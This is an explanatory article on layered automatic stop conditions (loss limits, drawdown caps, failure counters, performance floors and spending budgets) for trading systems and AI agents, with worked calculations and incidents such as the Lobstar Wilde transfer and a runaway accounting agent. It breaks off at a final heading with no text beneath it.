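# Layered automatic stop conditions for trading systems and AI agents

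## What a stop condition is and how it came to automated systems

A stop condition is a rule that restricts or halts an automated system when one measured quantity crosses a threshold. Trading firms apply such rules to programs that send orders to a market. Developers now also apply them to AI agents, which are programs, often built around a language model, that repeatedly choose and carry out actions without a person approving each step. Operators often run several stop conditions at once, as layers of protection. Four kinds are common. A loss or spending limit caps how much the system may lose or spend over a period. A consecutive-failure counter halts the system after several failed actions in a row. A drawdown cap halts it when the account falls too far below its highest value, and a rolling performance floor halts it when average results over a recent period drop too low.

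### Where the stop sits in the loop

An unattended system repeatedly observes, decides, acts and records the result. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes the trading version of this loop. At each decision time, the program collects prices, indicators and news into a prompt (the language model's input), asks the model for orders, and sends them to a broker or simulator. The resulting positions go into the next prompt. An agent that books travel or repairs software runs the same loop with different actions, such as a payment or a tool call (a request from the model to an outside program).

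A stop condition can enter this loop at two points. A pre-action check runs between deciding and acting, and tests an order, payment or tool call before it leaves the system. A post-action check runs after the result is recorded. In February 2026, a crypto trading bot named Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger its entire holdings instead of a small tip. The bot put the sum at about $250,000, according to the consumer finance site Finder. A pre-action limit on the size of a single transfer would have blocked the payment, whereas a post-action check would have detected the loss only after the money was gone.

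A stop condition is ordinary code outside the model, and it applies whatever the model has written. An instruction to the model, such as the "make no mistakes" in Lobstar Wilde's instructions, is not a stop condition, though instructions do sometimes work. When Wang added to a prompt one sentence asking for 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cut its share in stocks by an average of 30.3 percentage points over six paired runs. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports a less successful case, from logs of agents trading with leverage, meaning positions larger than the money behind them. The developers required each agent to state, before opening a position, how far the price could move before the exchange would close the position by force. The agents complied 45% of the time and chose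 the same sizes anyway. Positions that came with the statement ended in forced closure more often than the others, 5.8% against 1.2%.

A stop condition is defined by four choices: the quantity it measures, its memory, its threshold and its action. The quantity can be dollars lost, dollars spent, failed calls or average return. The memory is how much history the measurement covers, which can be a single action, the current day, everything since the account's peak, or a rolling window such as the last 60 days. For example, a rule might refuse new orders until the next day once the account has lost 2,000 dollars since the morning. Its quantity is loss, its memory is one day, its threshold is 2,000 dollars, and its action is to refuse orders.

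A soft limit gives a warning that a person can override, while a hard limit blocks the operation outright. Some rules go further and flatten the account (close all open positions) or shut the program down. A stop condition trips when the quantity crosses the threshold and the system carries out the action.

### The several meanings of "circuit breaker"

Engineers and traders often call a stop condition a circuit breaker, but the term has other meanings that are easy to confuse with this one. It originally meant an electrical switch that opens automatically when too much current flows through a wire.

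Stock exchanges borrowed the name "circuit breaker" for halts that cover a whole market. According to IT Brew, the New York Stock Exchange pauses trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index drops 7%, does so again at 13%, and closes for the day at 20%. These levels were set in 2012, after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, an automated sale of 75,000 contracts, worth 4.1 billion dollars, set off a chain of computer-driven buying and selling, and the Dow Jones index fell about 9% in about ten minutes before recovering much of the loss. A market-wide halt depends only on the index, so one firm's program can empty the firm's account on a calm day without triggering it.

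In programming, a circuit breaker is a software pattern in which code stops calling a failing service for a while and tries it again later. An unrelated training method for language models, also called circuit breaking, is meant to interrupt the internal activity that leads to harmful answers. A stop condition in the strict sense belongs to one firm or one agent. It measures that system's own orders, spending and results, and halts only that system.

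### Measuring profit, loss and risk

Most stop conditions on a trading system measure money, and a week that looks healthy by one measure can look worrying by another. Suppose an account starts with 100,000 dollars and closes the next five days as follows.

| Day | Closing value ($) | Profit or loss ($) | Return | High-water mark ($) | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | – | – | 100,000 | 0% |
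| 1 | 101,000 | +1,000 | +1.00% | 101,000 | 0% |
| 2 | 103,000 | +2,000 | +1.98% | 103,000 | 0% |
| 3 | 101,500 | −1,500 | −1.46% | 103,000 | 1.46% |
| 4 | 99,500 | −2,000 | −1.97% | 103,000 | 3.40% |
| 5 | 101,000 | +1,500 | +1.51% | 103,000 | 1.94% |

Profit or loss is the change in the account's value over a period, leaving out deposits and withdrawals. The high-water mark is the highest value the account has reached, so it never falls. Drawdown is the fall from the high-water mark to the present value, usually given as a percentage of the mark. On day 5 the account is up 1,000 dollars since the start but 2,000 dollars below its high-water mark. The worst drawdown of the week is 3.40%, on day 4.

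A loss is unrealised while the system holds the position and realised once it sells. Suppose the 1,500 dollars lost on day 3 came from 500 shares that fell from 60 to 57 dollars. If the agent sells 200 of them, it realises a loss of 600 dollars, and the other 900 dollars remain unrealised. If it sells none, the loss counted towards a limit on realised losses is still zero, however far the shares have fallen.

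Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, a measure of how widely they scatter around their average. For the five daily returns above it is 1.80%. To express it per year, analysts multiply by the square root of the number of trading days, about 252, because independent daily moves partly cancel one another out:

1.80% × √252 ≈ 28.6%

The Sharpe ratio divides the average return above the risk-free rate (what safe government bills pay) by the volatility. The average daily return here is 0.212%, or 53.5% over 252 days. With a risk-free rate of zero, for simplicity, the ratio is

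53.5 / 28.6 ≈ 1.87

That figure means almost nothing after five days, though many professional funds would be glad of it. Even much longer records are weak evidence of a strategy's true performance. Wang examined 26 results from a leaderboard of trading agents and computed a plausible range for each one's true Sharpe ratio. The typical 95% range was 3.9 units wide, enough to include both excellent and ruinous strategies.

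### False trips and detection delay

Because the measurements are so noisy, a stop condition can go wrong in two ways. It can stop a healthy system that has only been unlucky, which is called a false trip, or it can respond too slowly to a real fault. Detection delay is the time, or the number of actions, between the start of a fault and the trip. Moving the threshold to reduce false trips usually increases detection delay, and vice versa. A small calculation shows by how much.

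Suppose an agent spends an average of 50 dollars a day on paid services, and its daily bills vary independently, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 dollars. A fault then raises the average to 60 dollars. A rule that stops the agent on any day above 70 dollars trips on 2.3% of healthy days, or once in 44 days. It trips on 15.9% of faulty days, so it detects the fault after about 6 days on average. Raising the threshold to 80 dollars reduces false trips to one in about 740 days but increases the average detection delay to 44 days. A bill of 72 dollars can come from a healthy or a faulty day, and either threshold treats the two cases the same way.

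Averaging the bills over several days can reduce both false trips and the time a fault lasts. Averaging over blocks of four days halves the standard deviation to 5 dollars, so the threshold can drop to 65 dollars. False trips then occur about once in 3,000 days and the fault lasts about 25 days, both improvements on the 80-dollar rule. The new rule does worse against a sudden fault. If the agent gets stuck repeating a purchase and spends 5,000 dollars in an hour, the rule doesn't trip until the block ends, up to four days later.

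### AI trading agents reach retail accounts

Until recently these were mostly problems for professional trading firms. In 2026 retail brokers opened customers' accounts to AI agents. The broker Public began offering agents in March and extended them to all users in August, according to NerdWallet's *5 Brokerage Features We’re Excited for in 2027*. On 27 May Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking language models to outside tools. Robinhood (2026) warned in the launch statement's risk disclosure that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". SoFi, Coinbase and Webull also opened to agents during the year, according to Finder.

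Robinhood then built agents into its own app. In late September, Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that all of the company's roughly 29 million customers would get access, and that more than 150,000 had already opened agentic accounts with the earlier tool. On the 27 October earnings call, available in Chinese translation in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), management said agentic accounts held over 250 million dollars. That is less than a tenth of one percent of the nearly 400 billion dollars on the platform, and about 1,700 dollars per account if the number of accounts had not changed since September. Roberts also reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day, or about 200 per account, so the figure probably includes requests for data as well as trades.

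The reported trading results of such agents are mixed, with more losses than gains. In Alpha Arena, a contest that the startup Nof1 ran in late 2025, eight leading models each received $10,000 in each of four two-week competitions. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the combined portfolio lost about a third of its capital and that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that the winner, Grok 4.20, gained 12% on average and made money in all four competitions, so the other seven models had only two profitable results in total. Two weeks is too short to separate skill from luck for any of the models.

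Barton and colleagues followed far more agents. In their first fleet, 3,505 accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days under a harsh fee of 2.3% per trade, and 16.2% ended in profit. In the second fleet, which traded mostly simulated money at live prices, 15% of the agents active in one August week were ahead, compared with 53% of a sample of human retail accounts. The human sample came from a leaderboard, so it may overstate how well human traders do. The simulation also made the agents' results look better, because it filled their orders without slippage, the cost of getting a worse price than the one on the screen.

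Wang's more controlled test supports the same conclusion. It replayed three periods of the US stock market for six models, and none of the 91 runs showed a significant return beyond what exposure to the market and to common investment styles explained. The models were small or mid-size, so stronger ones might do better. However, Barton and colleagues tested frontier models on 416 recorded trading situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions.

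Some accounts did beat the market, but their records show why a final return is a poor guide to safety. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes a software engineer's agent that made about 7% in 30 days on a simulated account while the S&P 500 rose 4.5%, with drawdowns of up to 22% along the way. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated account that gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, against 14.4% for a fund tracking the S&P 500. The system also had a mode that used language models, but fixed rules made the decisions throughout that period, so the gain is not evidence of a model's skill. The account's maximum drawdown was 26.8%, against 6.3% for the fund, and its Sharpe ratio was lower. A 20% drawdown cap would have been triggered, but it is hard to say whether the owner would have ended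 up richer or poorer, because the account won back part of its summer losses in August.

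## Why a single limit misses some failures

A drawdown cap misses some failures because they leave an account's drawdown unchanged, and others deepen the drawdown so slowly that the cap trips months later. Loss limits, failure counters and performance floors have different gaps, which can be compared using a worked example.

### The example account

The example account starts with 100,000 dollars. Its returns have a volatility of 16% a year, or about 1% a day (16% / √252 ≈ 1.01%). When the strategy is healthy, it has a Sharpe ratio of 1. With a risk-free rate of zero, it then earns an average of 16% a year, or about 0.063% a day. A typical daily swing is therefore about sixteen times as large as the average daily gain.

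Four stop conditions guard the account:

- The daily loss limit halts trading until the next day once the account has lost 3% since the previous close.
- The losing-day counter halts trading after five losing days in a row.
- The drawdown cap halts trading when the account falls 15% below its high-water mark.
- The rolling performance floor halts trading when the average return over the last 60 trading days drops below a minimum. The owner chooses the minimum according to how many false trips are tolerable.

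Some published trading programs have similar settings. The defaults listed in *Circuit Breakers*, a documentation page for the open-source program KlawTrade, include a 3% daily limit, a 15% drawdown limit and a halt after five losses in a row. Unlike the example account, KlawTrade counts losing trades rather than losing days. It also has a 7% weekly limit and no rolling performance floor. Another program, NeuraTrade, pauses for an hour after three losing trades, warns at a 15% drawdown and halts at 20%.

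### Six failures and four stops

The account can fail in at least six ways:

- **Fast runaway:** the program repeats an order or a purchase and loses money within minutes.
- **Broken tool:** a data feed or outside program fails on every call, and the agent keeps calling it.
- **Ordinary bad days:** the account loses about 1% a day for a week or two, and no single day is unusual.
- **Lost edge:** the strategy's average return turns negative and stays there.
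- **Irreversible mistake:** the agent makes one wrong payment that nobody can take back.
- **Stale monitor:** the stop conditions use old prices or an old balance while the account goes on trading.

In the table, "early" means the rule trips in time to prevent most of the loss, "late" means it trips after much of the loss has happened, and "never" means the failure alone does not trip it.

| Failure | 3% daily loss limit | Five losing days | 15% drawdown cap | 60-day performance floor |
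|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast runaway | Early | Never | Late | Late |
| Broken tool | Never | Never (early if it counts failed calls) | Never | Never |
| Ordinary bad days | Never | Early | Never | Late or never |
| Lost edge | Never, except by chance | Never, except by chance | Late | Late |
| Irreversible mistake | Late or never | Never | Late or never | Late or never |
| Stale monitor | Never | Never | Never | Never |

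If a runaway program loses 1,000 dollars a minute, starting from the account's high-water mark, the daily limit trips after three minutes and the drawdown cap after fifteen. The performance floor uses closing values, so it cannot trip before the evening, and the losing-day counter counts the entire loss as one losing day.

A broken tool may not move any money. If every order fails, the account keeps its old positions, so a loss limit trips only if the market happens to fall. A counter of failed calls would respond much sooner. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report in which a tool failed on a corrupted entry in a company's ledger. The accounting agent kept trying to correct the entry, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and running up about 50,000 dollars in charges. At roughly 3.30 dollars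 a call, stopping after five failures would have limited the cost to about 17 dollars. This assumes that the software recorded the calls as failures. If each paid call succeeded and only the correction failed, the count would have stayed at zero, and only a spending limit would have helped.

Trading software often has a separate rule for such errors. KlawTrade halts after three system errors in five minutes, and the example settings in *Circuit Breakers*, a guide to the RustyBT trading library, allow five. Companies that run other kinds of agent seem less prepared. Cognizant's *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026) surveyed corporate managers of technology spending and found that 97% of organisations had seen an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity. Only 32% had a safeguard that stops an agent stuck repeating itself, the least used safeguard in the survey.

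The losing-day counter is the only one of the four rules that responds early to a run of ordinary bad days. Five daily losses of 1% total 4.9%, and ten total only 9.6%, so the drawdown cap doesn't trip. The 60-day average falls to about −0.03% a day after five such losses and −0.11% after ten, so the performance floor trips late or not at all, depending on the owner's minimum. However, the counter often trips falsely, because a healthy account has five losing days in a row about three times a year.

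None of the four rules can prevent an irreversible mistake such as Lobstar Wilde's transfer, because all four check only after an action has happened. Even then, they may not trip, because if the software records the transfer as a withdrawal, it won't count as a loss under any of them.

When a monitor stops updating, every rule that relies on it stops working. If the recorded balance stays at 100,000 dollars, the calculated daily loss is zero and the calculated drawdown doesn't change, even if the account is losing money. It is easy to build a partial version of this fault by accident. Iorkumbul's *Implementing a Daily Loss Limit and Drawdown Circuit Breaker in MQL5* describes trading programs that check their loss limit only when a new price bar (a summary of prices over a fixed interval) begins, or that count only realised losses. Either program can exceed its limit without its logs showing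 it. A monitor can also leave out an account. According to the SEC, the US markets regulator, the brokerage Knight Capital had not linked certain automated controls to the account that received a faulty router's trades on 1 August 2012. The remedy is to add a rule that uses a different measurement, such as one that halts trading when the newest price is too old.

### How a slow loss passes under a daily limit

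Suppose the example account loses exactly 0.2% every day. After 60 trading days its value is

100,000 × 0.998⁶⁰ ≈ 88,700 dollars

The account has lost about 11%, and its largest daily loss was a fifteenth of the daily limit. Losing every day would trip the losing-day counter on day five, but a small irregularity can prevent that. If the account repeatedly loses 0.3% a day for four days and gains 0.2% on the fifth, it still loses an average of 0.2% a day, but the counter never gets past four. The drawdown cap trips on day 81, nearly four months after the loss began.

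MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) describes a similar run of steady daily losses at hedge funds that trade US shares using computer models. Goldman Sachs estimated that they lost 4.2% from June to late July 2025, or about 0.11% a day over 38 trading days, while the US market rose by around 8%. Losses at that average pace would not have reached the example account's daily limit or its drawdown cap. The funds reportedly won back part of the money in the last week of July, so a slow loss does not prove that a strategy has stopped working.

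Agents that spend money can also lose it slowly. The security organisation OWASP, as quoted in SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption*, gives the example of an agent that reprocesses its growing history at every turn. Each turn's cost rises from about a tenth of a cent to 50 cents by turn 100. If the rise is even, the session costs about 25 dollars without ever tripping a limit of one dollar per request. Many such sessions together cost hundreds of dollars.

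Real trading losses are less regular than 0.2% a day, so the useful comparison is between two noisy accounts. Let the strategy's Sharpe ratio fall from 1 to −1, which turns an average gain of 16% a year into an average loss of 16%. Landolfi (2026), in *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion*, uses a standard model of daily returns that, with 252 trading days a year, becomes

daily return = (16% / √252) × (S / √252 + z)

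Here S is the Sharpe ratio and z is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The daily return falls below −3% when z is below −3.04 for the healthy account (S = 1) and below −2.91 for the failing one (S = −1). The daily probabilities are 0.00119 and 0.00179. With 252 trading days in a year, the healthy account trips the limit about 0.30 times a year and the failing one about 0.45 times.

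The daily limit therefore provides almost no information about the change. If an owner thinks the account is equally likely to be healthy or failing, a trip should raise their estimate of the probability of failure from 50% to only 60%, and a full year without a trip should lower it to 46%. These figures use closing values. A limit that also checks during the day would trip up to twice as often for both healthy and failing accounts, and the ratio between their trip rates would be nearly the same. Real returns also have more extreme days than the normal model predicts, which would make the two rates even more similar.

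The same year of returns is much better evidence of whether an account is healthy or failing. The healthy account's yearly return averages +16% and the failing account's averages −16%, each with a standard deviation of 16%. Checking whether the year ended in profit therefore identifies the account correctly about 84% of the time.

A month of returns is too short to test reliably whether a strategy has lost its edge. Sinclair (2025), in *Why You Can't Tell if Your Strategy "Stopped Working" (Statistically Speaking)*, simulated five years of a strategy that earned 10% a year with 20% volatility, then removed its edge for 21 trading days. In the first run, the month without an edge returned +7.5%. In 7.5% of 3,000 further runs, that month beat more than 90% of the earlier months. The table therefore lists the performance floor as "late" for a lost edge, even though the rule is intended for that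 failure.

### Why tightening a limit does not help

The natural response is to tighten the daily limit, but the same model shows that this makes each trip less informative.

| Daily loss limit | Trips a year, healthy | Trips a year, failing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 5.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 37 | 44 | 1.2 |

A 1% daily limit halts a healthy account about one day in seven. The owner could learn something by counting these halts over a year, but that count would be a second rule, based on a year of data. The daily limit itself resets each morning, whatever its threshold.

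Each of the four rules uses different information from the account's record. The daily limit uses the size of one day's loss. The losing-day counter covers up to five days but ignores how large the losses were. The drawdown cap uses only the account's peak and present values. The performance floor uses the average of 60 days and ignores their order. Changing a rule's threshold doesn't add the information it leaves out.

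A weekly limit catches some losses that a daily limit misses. According to KlawTrade's documentation, its 7% weekly limit is there for daily losses that stay just under the daily limit. Three days at −2.9% would trip it, since they add up to about 8.5%. The slow loss of 0.2% a day adds up to only 1% a week, so the weekly limit misses it too.

Two rules with the same name can also use different lookback periods. By default, RustyBT measures drawdown from the highest value of the last 30 days, and its examples halt trading at a 10% drawdown. An account that loses a steady 0.2% a day is never more than about 6% below its 30-day peak, so it loses 40% of its value in a year without tripping the rule. A drawdown cap measured from the all-time high, like the one in the example account, trips on day 82.

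### Could one statistic replace all four rules?

If the rules differ mainly in memory, a single statistic that covers every length of memory might replace them. Engineers who monitor factory processes have studied this question for decades. In *Design and Analysis of Simultaneous Control Charting Schemes*, Abeygunawardana (2007) found that a chart tuned to one size of change is less sensitive to changes further from that size. Abeygunawardana recommends running several charts together, including one that tests only the latest value. The combination detects a wide range of changes, but it raises more false alarms unless the engineer loosens each chart's threshold.

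Romano, Eckley and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics*, go further and cover all window lengths at once. In one of their simulations, a moving window of 50 observations quickly detected a change of one standard deviation but missed a change of 0.2. (The example account's fall from a Sharpe ratio of 1 to −1 is smaller still, at 0.13 standard deviations a day.) Their statistic takes the most extreme result over every possible window. For the example account, the score of one window is

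score = (sum of daily shortfalls over the last w days) / √w

A day's shortfall is how far its return falls below the healthy average, in units of daily volatility, and w is the length of the window in days. The statistic is the highest score over all values of w. Checking every window used to be too slow for long records, but an algorithm now processes a million observations in less than a second. *focus and focus-cpt* (Romano, Ward and colleagues, 2026) provides it as free packages for R and Python, so a small trading operation could use it today.

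The objection is therefore partly right. An owner who runs daily, weekly and monthly limits on the same returns only to detect a change in performance could replace them with this one statistic. Even the drawdown cap is closely related to CUSUM, the running sum that the method builds on.

But the statistic measures evidence of a change, and an owner may also want to limit losses whatever their cause. A single day at −3% scores 3.04. If the owner sets the stop at that score, a steady loss of 0.2% a day doesn't trigger it until day 136, when the account has lost about 24%. The 15% drawdown cap triggers 54 days earlier. It doesn't require proof that the strategy has failed, because its threshold is based on how much the owner is willing to lose.

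The statistic also needs a reliable estimate of how the system performs when it is working well, which trading records rarely provide. By Landolfi's formula, a Sharpe ratio of 1 measured over three years has a standard error of about 0.7, so the true value could easily be 0.3 or 1.7. One version of the method estimates the earlier average from the data, but with such a short record that estimate is still imprecise.

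Finally, returns are only one stream of data, and the 2026 packages can combine several, with a different model for each. An owner could therefore add the number of failed calls and detect a broken tool with the same statistic. A mistaken transfer would still go through, because it wouldn't affect the statistic until the money had left. A stale feed would cause errors in the statistic, as it does in the four separate rules.

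## Loss and spending limits

An owner who sets a loss limit has to decide how much to risk, which losses count, when the count resets, and whether the software checks the limit before or after it acts. Two 3% limits that differ in any of the last three choices can stop the same account at different times.

### What counts as a loss

Topstep tests traders on simulated accounts and funds those who pass. Its *What is the Daily Loss Limit* sets the limit for a simulated 100,000-dollar account at 2,000 dollars of net loss, including commissions, fees, and realised and unrealised results. When the loss reaches that amount, the software closes every open position, cancels pending orders and rejects new ones until the next trading day begins at 5 p.m. US Central time.

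Fees matter most for a system that trades often. At the 2.3% fee that Barton and colleagues' first fleet paid, fourteen trades of 10,000 dollars incur 3,220 dollars in fees. That is enough to trip the example account's 3% limit even if no price moves, provided the limit counts fees.

FTMO, a similar company, also has a 3% daily loss limit on a 100,000-dollar account but calculates it differently from the example account. Each midnight, it sets a floor by subtracting 3,000 dollars from the account's balance, and the account's equity (its value including open positions) must stay above that floor all day. A balance of 102,000 dollars gives a floor of 99,000 dollars. If the next midnight's balance is 101,000 dollars, the floor drops to 98,000 dollars.

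A balance normally excludes open positions, which matters when they are held overnight. Suppose an account with a balance of 100,000 dollars and a floor of 97,000 dollars carries an unrealised loss of 2,000 dollars past midnight. Its equity is 98,000 dollars, so it starts the day with only 1,000 dollars to lose. With an unrealised gain of 2,000 dollars instead, it could lose 5,000 dollars.

A limit also needs an action that runs when it is reached. On Topstep's newer platform, traders can set a personal daily limit, but the default action is "Do Nothing", so the limit has no effect unless the trader chooses another action.

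### Daily resets and total limits

A daily loss limit starts counting from zero at each reset. An agent that trades around the clock can lose 2.9% just before midnight and 2.9% just after, or 5.7% within minutes, without triggering a 3% limit. A limit that always covers the last 24 hours prevents this by counting both losses.

The previous section's slow loss of 0.2% a day passes under a daily limit because of these resets, and so does a much faster one. After twenty trading days at −2.9%, the account is down to

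100,000 × 0.971²⁰ ≈ 55,500 dollars

A total limit never resets. If the owner also stops the account after a total loss of 10,000 dollars, trading halts on day four. However, a total limit measured from the starting capital becomes looser as the account grows. An account that has grown from 100,000 to 130,000 dollars can lose 40,000 before the limit stops it.

### Limits on single orders and positions

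Daily and total limits respond to losses that have already happened, whereas limits on orders and positions restrict how much the system can put at risk. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), published by FIA, the trade association for futures markets, recommends that software reject any order above a set size, repeat the check when a program changes an existing order, and refuse orders in any instrument that has no limit set.

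A position limit caps the total holding. The check should include working orders, which are orders sent but not yet filled. Suppose the limit is 50,000 dollars, the account holds 30,000 dollars of a stock, and buy orders for another 15,000 are waiting. The software should reject a new order for 10,000 dollars, because the holding would reach 55,000 if everything filled. If the check left out working orders, a program could exceed the limit by sending dozens of orders before the first one filled. FIA describes position limits as a "speed bump", partly because a trading system may not have data on positions the firm has taken elsewhere.

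Exchanges offer similar checks. The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2020) describes a daily limit at the New York Stock Exchange on the total value of a firm's purchases and sales, including orders not yet traded. A program that buys and sells the same $10,000 of shares fifty times ends with no position but uses $1 million of this limit. When a firm reaches its limit, the exchange can notify it, block new orders, or block new orders and cancel most of the waiting ones, depending on what the firm chose beforehand.

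In the United States, an SEC rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. *Market Access Rule*, from the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, found that some brokers still lacked pre-trade limits.

Retail customers who connect AI agents get less uniform protection. Finder compared six products, and only Coinbase for Agents listed capital limits and trade-size caps that the user can set. Robinhood gives the agent a separately funded account, so the deposit works as a rough total limit. Webull connects the agent directly to the customer's main account.

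### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

Lobstar Wilde's creator, Nik Pash, explained the mistaken transfer in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. A tool name longer than 200 characters crashed the bot's session, and Pash started a new one. The bot recovered its habit of tipping strangers from its old logs, but not the fact that it already held about 52 million tokens, a gift from a stranger who had created a cryptocurrency in its name. It bought about $300 worth of the same token for a tip. It then checked its balance, treated the whole balance as the new purchase, and sent all of it.

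ChainCatcher reports a different explanation. The bot sent 52,439,283 tokens when the intended tip was about 52,439, possibly because it misread the token's decimal places. A limit of 1,000 dollars per transfer would have blocked the payment in either case, because it applies to the amount regardless of the bot's reasoning.

SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* puts the tokens' value at about 441,000 dollars at the time of the transfer. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes and reportedly got only about 40,000 dollars, probably because there were too few buyers. Even by the lower figure, the loss was about 40 times the 1,000-dollar limit.

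Like a size limit, comparing the balance before and after a transaction might have prevented the loss. Pash mentions this check, which would have shown how many tokens the bot had just bought. It addresses this particular mistake, whereas a size limit also covers mistakes that nobody has anticipated. Finder concluded that the safeguards it recommends would not have stopped the transfer, partly because it happened before anyone could react. A check in the payment code can still block a transfer that happens too fast for a person to respond to an alert.

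The token had existed for only a few days, so an owner could easily have had no limit set for it. Under FIA's advice, the software would then have refused every transfer of the token, including the small tips that Pash wanted. A limit on the size of each transfer would still allow 441 transfers of 1,000 dollars each, so the software must also check a daily cap on total transfers before each payment.

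### How far a loss can overshoot its limit

Overshoot is the amount by which the final loss exceeds the limit. It arises because prices can jump between two checks, because selling incurs slippage, and because orders already on their way can still fill. Suppose the account was within its limit at the last check. From then on it can lose money only on its open positions and on orders that still fill, so for an account that buys shares

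final loss ≤ L + (V + Q) × (g + s)

Here L is the limit, V is the value of the open positions and Q is the value of the orders that can still fill. The variable g is the largest fall in price between two checks, and s is the further fall, including fees, before the system has sold everything.

Suppose the example account, with a limit of 3,000 dollars, holds 70,000 dollars of shares and has sent buy orders for another 20,000. On an ordinary afternoon with frequent checks, g might be 0.1% and s 0.2%. The final loss is then at most

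3,000 + 90,000 × 0.003 = 3,270 dollars

Now suppose trading pauses for an announcement, the shares reopen 5% lower, and selling them costs another 0.5%. The bound becomes

3,000 + 90,000 × 0.055 = 7,950 dollars

Lowering the loss limit to 1,000 dollars still leaves a possible loss of 5,950 dollars. Keeping the limit at 3,000 dollars and halving the positions and orders reduces the possible loss to 5,475 dollars. A loss limit therefore guarantees little without a position limit, and even with both, the maximum loss depends on a guess about the largest possible price jump.

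Overshoot is often small. In Topstep's example, a 200-dollar limit closes an account at a loss of 209 dollars in a fast market. If prices recover while the system is selling, the final loss can also end up below the limit.

### Checking all day or only at the close

A daily loss limit checked throughout the day trips up to twice as often as one checked only at the close. The extra trips come from days when the account falls 3% by noon and recovers by the evening. Topstep also monitors its total loss limit throughout the day, and closes the positions as soon as the account touches the limit, even if the final balance ends above it.

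A result known as the reflection principle explains the factor of two. Suppose the account's value moves continuously during the day and is equally likely to rise or fall from any point. Once it touches −3%, it has an equal chance of finishing the day above or below that level. Half of the days with a touch therefore finish below −3%. Every day that finishes below −3% must also have touched it on the way, so

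P(touch −3% during the day) = 2 × P(finish below −3%)

The healthy example account drifts slightly upward, which barely changes the result. It trips the limit about 0.30 times a year when checked at the close and 0.61 times when checked continuously. The increase is usually smaller in real markets because prices jump and part of each day's movement happens while the market is closed.

Raising the continuous limit slightly, from 3% to about 3.2%, removes the extra false trips and brings the rate back to 0.30 a year. Continuous checking still gives the owner a much faster response to a runaway program, which could empty the account before a check at the close.

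### Spending limits for AI agents

For an agent that calls paid models and tools, the loss to limit is the money spent on those calls. Providers usually charge for each token (a short piece of text) in both the prompt and the answer, so nobody knows the exact cost of a call until the model has finished. If the software adds up costs only after each call, spending can exceed the cap by the cost of the last call, or of all the calls in progress if several are running at once.

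To keep an agent within its spending cap, the software can reserve money before each call and settle afterwards. Suppose the cap is $10 and the agent has spent $9.20. The software estimates from the length of the prompt and the maximum length of the answer that the next call will cost at most $0.50. That would bring the total to $9.70, so the software reserves the money and sends the call. The call costs $0.12, so the software releases the other $0.38, and the total becomes $9.32. The next call has a longer prompt and an estimate of $0.90. It could bring the total to $10.22, so the software refuses it. Spending cannot exceed the cap as long as no call costs more than its estimate.

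Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, compared this procedure with five existing arrangements on a task in which an agent keeps retrying. With a cap of two cents, all five overspent in 30 out of 30 runs. Three of them limited the number of steps instead of the cost, and the other two checked the cost only after each call. Khan's software, which reserves budget before each call, never overspent. The settings made the runs nearly identical, so each set of 30 amounts to one demonstration, but the software also stayed within its cap in 160 runs that varied more. A four-line counter with the same cost estimates did equally well for a single agent, so the benefit came from the reservation and not from the software's other features.

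Agent budgets can have several levels, much like trading limits. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends checking three budgets before each call: one for each cycle of the agent's loop, one for each task and one for each day. The cycle budget catches a single runaway loop, the task budget catches a request that needs too much work in total, and the daily budget catches sustained heavy use. It also suggests slowing calls as the daily budget runs low, so that a busy but healthy day doesn't end in a sudden halt.

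### A catalogue of overspending

Khan also catalogued 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending between 2023 and 2026. The cases come from public bug reports for 21 open-source projects, which Khan searched for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Khan kept 110 of the 167 candidate reports: the 63 confirmed cases, 28 gaps that a project's maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases.

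A second rater largely agreed with Khan's labels for the reports (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.84). But those labels sorted the reports into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements and feature requests. Khan counted the 63 confirmed incidents using a different grouping, so that exact number is less certain.

Khan sorted all 110 reports into eight groups by cause:

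- retry loops (27 reports)
- missing or wrong information about costs (22)
- prompts that keep growing (13)
- growth in stored data (13)
- no working budget feature (12)
- work that agents hand to sub-agents (11)
- settings that the software silently drops (6)
- images and other media that inflate the bill (6)

The two raters agreed only moderately on these groups, with a kappa of 0.44, because many incidents have more than one cause.

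The largest documented loss is about 2,150 dollars, and another user lost 235 dollars in four days. Both are far below the 50,000-dollar bill in the accounting case that Churchill retells. Companies rarely post bills that large in public bug trackers, so the catalogue probably misses the most expensive cases. It also cannot be used to estimate how common overspending is, because Khan selected projects partly for having budget problems. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it, but a catalogue of failures would be unlikely to contain one.

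### Several agents on one budget

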